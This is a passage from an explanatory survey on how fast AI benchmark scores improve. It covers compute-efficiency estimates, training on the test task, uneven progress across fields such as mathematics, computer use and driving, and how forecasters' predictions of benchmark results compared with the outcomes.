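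*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates from real data that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no improvement in methods) to 50. The estimate assumes that better methods help small and large models equally, which the paper had too little data to test.

Comparing individual models can give a misleading estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that drop repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

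Mertens and colleagues studied far more models, 809 released between October 2022 and March 2025, but used only one main benchmark, MMLU-Pro. They estimated the effect of compute while controlling for release period and developer. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5 per year, which is well within the Rosetta paper's range.

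One study attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. It compares Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2% after correction for guessing, with GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The study estimates that the extra compute alone should have added 2.9. Better methods across the field added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than these factors predict, which lowered the gain by 1.3.

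That result depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. If the estimate is ten times too high and the effect of compute stays the same, compute's contribution falls to 2.1 and GPT-4.5's shortfall shrinks to about 0.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without Thompson's estimates and still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier, so that conclusion is better supported than the exact percentage.

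Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Microsoft's models matched those of small developers while using about a sixtieth of the compute. Such an advantage may come partly from better training, but also partly from training on material that resembles the test.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers can prepare a model for a test by training it on similar questions, even without using the test's own. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare if some have had more of it than others.

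They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe practices such as adding instructions and answers to the main training data. The researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log(compute) − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy then rises with compute. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

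The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

The researchers also tested their explanation by recreating the gap using only older models. They compared models that had received the extra training with the same models without it, then gave both groups more training.

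| Comparison at equal compute | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer and older models, after the same task training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without task training | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups, after further task training for both | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The newer models' lead on MMLU seems to come from its multiple-choice format. When the researchers measured the probability a model gave each full answer, instead of listing the options, the gap shrank to 0.8 points. Two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, are normally scored by these probabilities, and newer models had no significant lead on them. Rewriting them as multiple-choice tests produced leads of 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same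 in both formats.

Extra training also made compute a better predictor of scores. Among the older models, a linear fit of MMLU scores to the logarithm of compute had an R² of 0.63 before the extra training and 0.95 after training on 64,000 examples. The training also revealed differences between models that had seemed no better than chance.

The newer models' higher scores still have practical value. A model that can solve word problems immediately is more useful than one that first needs 600,000 examples. Newer models could also be much smaller for the same compute, and so cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matched Llama 2 70B. But if the advantage came from developers preparing for particular tasks, there is little reason to expect it on other tasks.

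This is a problem for estimates of how fast methods improve, since the sixfold figure includes any benefit from task training. The Rosetta paper's use of 38 benchmarks reduces the problem somewhat, because preparing a model for all of them is harder than preparing it for MMLU and GSM8K. Correcting the figure would be difficult because, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out, equalising models' task training takes substantial extra training, and suitable data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks.

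Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, reached a partly similar result without retraining any models. They used thousands of open-weight models that developers had already adapted in different ways, and estimated how high the best ones scored at each level of compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. For each of six benchmarks, they drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below.

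On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, curves fitted to one group of models worked nearly as well for the next group, released a few months later. Even models released up to March 2026 mostly scored below the curves. The best score for a given amount of pre-training compute therefore changed little on these tests, as one would expect if much of the earlier improvement had come from preparation.

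Mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, the best expected score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of each gain may come from more compute, because a developer can train a model of the same size on more text. But Zhang and colleagues also found that mathematics scores rose at equal compute, mainly among the models trained with the most compute.

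### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for correct answers, can raise its scores a lot with little extra compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for which this stage used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

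Total training compute is a poor guide in such cases. If o1 split its training compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning in the same proportions as R1-Zero, which OpenAI has not confirmed, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total by only a third. With a k of 0.168, that predicts a gain of 0.05 units, but the Rosetta paper puts o3 0.23 units above o1. Other improvements may have contributed, but total compute is an incomplete measure if an operation used for reinforcement learning can improve capability far more than one used for pre-training.

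Gains that require so little extra compute can't continue for long at the same rate. After one tenfold increase in its compute, reinforcement learning in this example uses 37.5% as much as pre-training. Another tenfold increase would more than triple total training compute.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how scores rise during this stage. They describe the share of problems a model solves with an S-shaped curve:

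R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. With a starting score of 30%, a ceiling of 60%, an M of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, a model reaches 45% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 20,000 and 57% after 100,000.

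The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other changes mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked best at first did worse with more compute, so a forecast has to start with the right recipe. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with their best recipe and accurately predicted the next 50,000.

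That was only a doubling of compute, much less than the increase from o1 to o3. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. It compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing results almost perfectly, but their predictions diverge later because only the S-shaped curve levels off. A good fit to a short run therefore can't show how far reinforcement learning will raise scores.

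### Computation at answer time

The preview version of o3 scored 76% or 88% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on how much computation it used for each answer. Both scores have the same training compute, so no value of k could explain the 12-point difference.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a developer can spread the cost of training over all later queries, but has to pay for answer-time computation on every query. Suppose $100 million of extra training raises a score as much as spending an extra dollar on computation for each answer. The extra training is cheaper only if the model will answer more than 100 million questions. For a benchmark of a few hundred questions, longer answers are far cheaper, so a record score can rise well before the same performance is affordable in everyday use.

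A fair comparison would need each model's training compute and answer-time compute, but answer-time compute is often unavailable too. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models out of their main analysis for this reason. When they included these models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

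## Differences in speed between kinds of skill

Zhang and colleagues compared open-weight models with the same pre-training compute and found that newer ones did much better in mathematics but hardly better on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. A composite index averages over such differences. It also helps to separate the level of capability in a field from its rate of improvement, because models can be far behind in one field and still improve there as fast as in any other.

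### Time horizons outside software

A mathematics score and a driving record have no common unit, so METR converted both to time horizons. Its original estimates came mostly from software tasks, and in July 2025 it extended them to nine other benchmarks. Only average scores were available for many of these, so METR estimated how long the tasks take people and assumed that a model's success rate falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer. It then calculated the time horizon that would produce the reported average.

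Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes. On one plausible curve, a model with a 20-minute horizon solves 80%, 50% and 20% of them respectively, an average of 50%. A model with a 40-minute horizon would average 63%, so a rise from 50% to 63% counts as one doubling of the horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential trends at different levels across kinds of skill. In mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of this skill, took people a median of about 112 seconds, and that the best systems of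 the time completed little more than 40% of them.

Driving improved more slowly. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the doubling rates broadly similar across the nine benchmarks, which is fair for most of them but not for driving.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters.

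| Field | Horizon now | Doubling time | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and fast | 128 minutes | 4 months | 17 hours | 1,092 hours |
| Behind and fast | 2 minutes | 4 months | 16 minutes | 17 hours |
| Ahead and slow | 128 minutes | 20 months | 3.2 hours | 7.4 hours |

The second field always trails the first by a factor of 64, or six doublings, so it reaches every level exactly two years later. It overtakes the third field after about two and a half years.

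Growth rates are also more reliable than the time horizons themselves, at least for METR's software tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is still far too small to explain a 40-fold gap between fields.

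*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) points out a different problem with comparing doubling times across fields. If a model does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, a tiny improvement greatly lengthens its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a year of progress raises a model's success rate from 50% to 55% on tasks at its old horizon. If making tasks ten times as long would cut the success rate from 50% to 9%, the horizon doubles in about three and a half years. If it would cut the rate only to 44%, the horizon doubles in about four months. A short doubling time can therefore mean fast progress or just a weak link between a task's length and its difficulty.

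Later estimates in the fast fields show improvement at least as rapid. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a long-running set of problems that combine mathematics and programming. The best horizon rose from 0.09 hours in March 2025 to 4.28 hours in March 2026, and a line through the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

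### Scores by field up to early 2026

The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report covers more fields than METR did, but reports most results as percentages. The table converts the gains to log-odds per year. The mathematics figures come from Epoch AI, and the science row accounts for guessing.

| Skill | Test | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
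| Contest mathematics | OTIS Mock AIME | 6% (Aug 2024) | 91% (Aug 2025) | 5.1 |
| Work on a command line | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20% (Feb 2025) | 77% (early 2026) | 2.6 |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 39% (Nov 2023) | 93% (late 2025) | 1.8 |
| Computer use | OSWorld | 12% (Apr 2024) | 66% (Nov 2025) | 1.7 |
| Robot arms in simulation | RLBench | 48% (2022) | 89% (2025) | 0.7 |
| College questions with images | MMMU | 81% (Mar 2025) | 88% (Feb 2026) | 0.6 |
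| Tax questions | TaxEval v2 | 75% (Nov 2024) | 77% (Feb 2026) | 0.1 |

The order is more reliable than the rates themselves, because log-odds rise faster on a test whose tasks are all about equally hard. Here too, the benchmarks with scores closest to human level are not always the ones improving fastest. On MMMU, the best model scores within half a point of the best human expert, but the rate of improvement is near the bottom of the table, perhaps because there is so little room left to improve. Scores on OSWorld started far below the human level and rose almost three times as fast.

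The strangest result is on the tax test, where GPT-4o's November 2024 version is less than three points behind the leader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out 15 months later. With about 1,500 questions, two models at this level need to differ by about three points to rule out chance, so the test provides no clear evidence of progress among the leaders. On CaseLaw v2, which asks about recent court decisions, GPT-4.1 from April 2025 comes second, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

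Models that went from 6% to 91% in contest mathematics very likely learned something useful about tax too. Faulty answers or overly strict grading may limit the scores, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The tests also mostly require an answer from a given document or set of facts, which models may have been good at for some time. Scores have risen more on Finance Agent, where a model has to look up information and build financial projections. GPT-5 scored 52%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released six months later, scored 63%.

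For self-driving cars, Stanford HAI mostly reports how many rides companies provide. Baidu's driverless service in China went from 4 million trips in 2024 to about 11 million in 2025. A company can increase its ride count by adding cars and cities, even if its software doesn't get much better.

### Tasks that are easy for people

Telling the time from a clock face takes a person a few seconds. On ClockBench, people read 90% of the valid clocks correctly, while the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4, read 51% correctly. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with one to three hours for the models.

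Clock-reading tests don't fit METR's scale well, because the time a person needs to read a clock is a very poor guide to how hard the task is for a model. A model with a time horizon of several hours in programming fails half the time at reading a clock, which takes a person seconds.

A score of 51% on ClockBench is low, but models may still be improving quickly on it. Eleven of the 15 models in Stanford HAI's ClockBench chart scored below 20%, so 51% may be on the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

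Household work is even further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest, the best team's system fully completed 12% of the tasks, which came from surveys of what people want robots to do at home. Both BEHAVIOR and RLBench run in simulation, and the gap between this result and RLBench's 89% comes largely from the tasks. RLBench tasks are short manipulations, while BEHAVIOR tasks are long activities that involve moving around a home.

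### Work that is hard to score

Researchers need human judges to score work that has no answer key. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, workers rated AI output on thousands of tasks from the labour market. Success rates rose at a similar pace for short and long tasks, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. It halved about every 14 months on OSWorld and about every three and a half months on OTIS Mock AIME. The comparison is loose because workers and automatic tests use different standards for success, but the difference in speed is large.

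METR's November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show how well models perform but not how fast they are improving. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

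Companies' own records show similar unevenness within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's research. According to the main figures in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

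*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate real ability. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores and METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. The gap in horizon length is too large to dismiss, and it fits METR's earlier findings that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result. The evidence for slower growth is less certain because it covers only four months, and staff who get a better model probably give it harder work, which would hold down its measured success.

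### Why some fields move faster

Automatic checking is probably the most important cause, since it makes a skill easier to train as well as to test. This is consistent with the speed-up that Epoch AI found in mathematics and programming. Commercial demand does not easily explain why contest mathematics improved fastest, since its market is small compared with that for office work.

A comparison within mathematics supports this. By December 2025, the best model scored 97% on contest problems that mostly have a short final answer. GPT-5.2 scored 36% on IMO-ProofBench, which grades full proofs. The two tests share a subject and much of the relevant text, although a proof is also harder to produce than an answer. Google's Aletheia then reached 92% on IMO-ProofBench. An automatic grader's scores correlated with human experts' scores at 0.93 or higher, so programs are becoming able to check proofs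 too.

But automatic scoring alone doesn't guarantee fast progress. A script marks every task in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, yet computer use started far behind. A program also scores WeirdML, which showed no speed-up.

A shortage of data is the usual explanation for slow progress in robotics. Stanford HAI calls it the biggest constraint, since each training example needs a physical robot or a detailed simulation, while language models learn from billions of existing pages. This fits the poor performance of household robots, but it fits driving less well, since METR found slow growth there even though Tesla can collect data from a huge number of customers' cars. Extra data also didn't fix clock reading when Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar designs but not on photographs or clocks with distorted dials. The training set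 was small, though, so a much larger one might work better.

The evidence that commercial priority makes some skills improve faster is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models have the profile that Burnham called "Claudiness". OpenAI's score on AutomationBench more than doubled in two months after the company trained for professional environments. But developers may also prioritize coding because it is easy to check, and nobody has separated the two explanations by training equally hard for a valuable skill that is difficult to score.

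Some apparent differences between fields come from the choice of benchmark. Vision looks nearly solved on MMMU but poor on ClockBench, and a robotics score could be 89% or 12% depending on the test. One test per field is therefore not enough to rank the fields, unless the gaps are as large as the one between mathematics and driving.

### How the mix of tests changes an index

Because models improve faster at some skills than others, the growth of a general index depends on what its designers include. Suppose an index covers two fields, and models start at 100 points in both, then gain 20 points a year in one and 4 in the other.

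| Weight of fast field | Weight of slow field | Growth per year | Index after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 16.8 points | 150.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.0 points | 136.0 |
| 20% | 80% | 7.2 points | 121.6 |

The models are the same in every row, but the index grows more than twice as fast in the first row as in the last. Starting levels don't affect these growth rates, so if models had started at 60 in the slow field, every index value would be lower but the index would grow just as fast.

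Changing an index's weights can also make progress appear to change speed. If the designers start with equal weights and later give the fast field 80%, the index's growth rises from 12 to 16.8 points a year, a 1.4-fold increase, although neither field has sped up. Adjusting the scale to avoid a jump on the day of the change wouldn't remove this effect.

The mix of skills in the ECI shifts without anyone choosing to change it. Tests in the fields where AI improves fastest reach their ceilings and lose influence first, so the slower fields count for more and the index grows more slowly. Growth recovers when designers write harder tests, often in mathematics and coding. New models are also scored mostly on new tests, so their place on the index depends on the fields those tests cover.

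Separate indices for separate fields show differences in speed that a composite index hides. Epoch AI found the steady pace of improvement on WeirdML only because it gave that test its own index. The trend isn't visible in the ECI, which averages WeirdML with other benchmarks.

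## Forecasts of benchmark scores compared with outcomes

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict benchmark scores months or years ahead, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress. Their forecasts were much more accurate for 2025 than for 2022, but experts' forecasts for 2026 were again too low.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the contest-mathematics test MATH, commissioned the first of these contests in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted what the best AI scores on four tests would be in June of each of the next four years. The tests were MATH, MMLU, the video recognition test Something Something v2, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system.

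Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other forecasters.

The table gives the median forecasts. For AI Digest, the last column shows how many participants' own 80% intervals contained the outcome.

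| Forecasters | Test and target date | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, Aug 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | no (90% interval) |
| Hypermind, Aug 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | no (90% interval) |
| Hypermind, Aug 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes (90% interval) |
| Hypermind, Aug 2021 | Altered CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes (90% interval) |
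| Hypermind, Aug 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | no (about 40–60%) |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | no |
| AI Digest | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | for 87% of participants |
| AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | for 87% |
| AI Digest | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | for 70% |
| AI Digest | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | for 86% |
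| AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | for 77% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | – |

Ten of the twelve outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks, because the same few advances in language models raised the scores on most of these tests.

### The first contest

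The largest forecasting errors were on MATH. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected scores to reach that level until around June 2025, about three years later.

Google published Minerva's result on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasts for later years would still have been wrong, but the comparison for a single year can depend heavily on one paper's publication date.

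Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range might have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval, but probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a forecast without this limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

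*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports much better results for the second year. Steinhardt's forecasts, published in July 2022, put the eventual MATH score of 69.6% at the 41st percentile and the MMLU score of 86.4% at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

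*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. The evidence is thin. Steinhardt explains that the experts' poor first-year forecasts were remarks in informal conversations, while the later ones were written predictions with a small reward for accuracy. People who volunteer for a forecasting contest may also forecast better than their colleagues.

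Some very accurate forecasts are less impressive once their dates are known. On Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, the Metaculus community's last forecast before the question closed in January 2025 was 95%, and the outcome was 94.8%. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a median forecast of 86.6% for MMLU in June 2023, with quartiles of 85.6% and 87.9%. That range is narrow and contains the right answer, so the forecast was probably made after GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023.

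### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields) to forecast AI progress, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI.

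| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists' record on the three benchmarks isn't terrible, since events given a probability of 20–25% should happen fairly often and 43.5% is close to even odds. The superforecasters did clearly worse, giving the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists.

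Some of that gap may be due to differences in which forecasters had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters' first forecasts put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt suggests that the specialists may have learned of the result in time, while some superforecasters may not have had enough time before the first deadline.

Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate.

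Forecasts about AI have also been too high. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned in 2019. Prieto found that when forecasters expected too much progress, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest forecasts for 2025 were the most accurate from any of the large contests. The median forecast for RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, was almost exactly right. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest tasks, participants expected a gain of 27 points, but the actual gain was 47. For MATH in 2022, Hypermind's forecasters had expected a gain of less than 6 points, and the actual gain was more than 43.

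Across the five tests, about 81% of the participants' 80% intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The hundreds of intervals are weaker evidence of good calibration than their number suggests, because they covered only five outcomes. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the analysis, and the 81% may still be based on the old figure. The participants did worse on AI companies' revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost twice the median forecast.

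The combined forecast for FrontierMath was the closest of all, at 40% against an outcome of 40.7%, probably because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

Forecasts for mathematics don't have a consistent bias of their own. They include the worst misses, on MATH in 2022 and at the Olympiad, but also some of the most accurate forecasts, on MATH in 2023 and FrontierMath in 2025. The clearest overestimate of 2022 was for image recognition on deliberately altered pictures, which tests reliability.

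AI Digest's participants were an unusual group, in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. People with such views might have been right about 2025 because they always expect fast progress, rather than because forecasters learned from their early mistakes. However, participants who expected such machines later than 2030 did at least as well on the benchmark questions, which is evidence against this explanation.

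LEAP's experts, a different group, greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, their median forecast for the best 2026 score was 14%, and they expected 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

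A reader commented under the results that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the experts' median forecast was equivalent to about two. With so few problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 points, so luck could explain a good part of the difference. Luck can also only raise the result here, because a lower score on a later set of problems would not cancel the 33%.

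In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of the year. The longest time horizon measured when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. One more doubling by December would bring the time horizon to about 6.2 hours, nearly twice the experts' median.

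The experts' longer forecast implies a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. But they gave only even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, which would mean doubling roughly every two and a half to three years after that. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 forecasting survey, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. By the following month, when Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) for Planned Obsolescence, she already considered the software engineering forecasts much too conservative. AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be fully scored until the year ends.

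### People compared with trend lines

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't outperform trend extrapolation.

That result comes from all 38 questions, many of which concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. It doesn't hold for benchmarks whose scores rise quickly. A forecaster who predicted no change on MATH in August 2021 would have missed by 43 points, more than Hypermind's crowd did. Extending the trend would not have helped much, since larger models had been only slightly better at MATH than smaller ones.

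Composite indices give trend lines more data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this approach by fitting a straight line to the best models' capabilities up to the start of September 2024 and extending it over the next year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because the line was fitted mostly to models from before the 2024 speed-up.

The researchers chose September 2024 because it was the hardest recent date for the method. OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, and every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model. A small error at such a moment is encouraging, but one test can't show how large the errors usually are. Repeating the forecast at many dates, as Epoch AI later did when it compared different curves, would give a fairer estimate.

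Extending the 2025 trend of 0.55 units a year gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The paper converts this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide partly because an error of 0.3 units, or about six months of progress, changes the time horizon threefold. It doesn't allow for a change in the trend, which could come from slower growth in computing or from AI speeding up research.

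Trend lines based on very few results can be badly wrong. *ForecastBench* measures how well AI systems predict real events. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* fitted lines to three data points and projected that AI would match superforecasters in December 2028 on the overall score, or in May 2034 on questions whose answers were already known. It warned that the dates would surely be far off. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched them, more than two years before the earlier date.

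### Why forecasts miss

A small error about the pace of progress can cause a large error in a forecast score, because S-shaped curves are steep in the middle. Suppose the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, and a benchmark's curve is as steep as ARC-AGI's. If progress arrives six months earlier than expected, the actual score is 81% when the forecast was 50%, an error of 31 percentage points. A forecast of 5% would be about 14 percentage points too low, and a forecast of 95% would be only 4 too low.

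Errors in percentage points are hard to compare across tests. AI Digest's participants underestimated the OSWorld score by 12.6 points and overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7.1 points, but the two errors are almost the same size in log-odds.

New methods are harder to account for in forecasts. Steinhardt published a list of possible improvements on MATH before the 2023 result, so the reasoning can be checked as well as the number. The list suggested a gain of about 14 points, and Steinhardt put the actual gain at 18. Afterwards, Steinhardt guessed that training the model on its own step-by-step solutions added 8 points, a larger model added 5, more data and a better balance between data and model size added 6, and less training on mathematical text took away 1. The list had included most of these factors, but it left out more general training data and the possibility that a new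 model might be worse prepared in some respect.

Forecasters can also overreact when a new method appears. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the 2025 survey had expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% that year and thought even 75% was reasonable. The researcher later blamed the overestimate partly on giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump and partly on assuming that models would solve nearly all the easier problems before the harder ones.

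Companies already have some of the information that forecasters lack. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU questions because they knew GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI published it. The other participants were partly guessing at a result that had already been measured.

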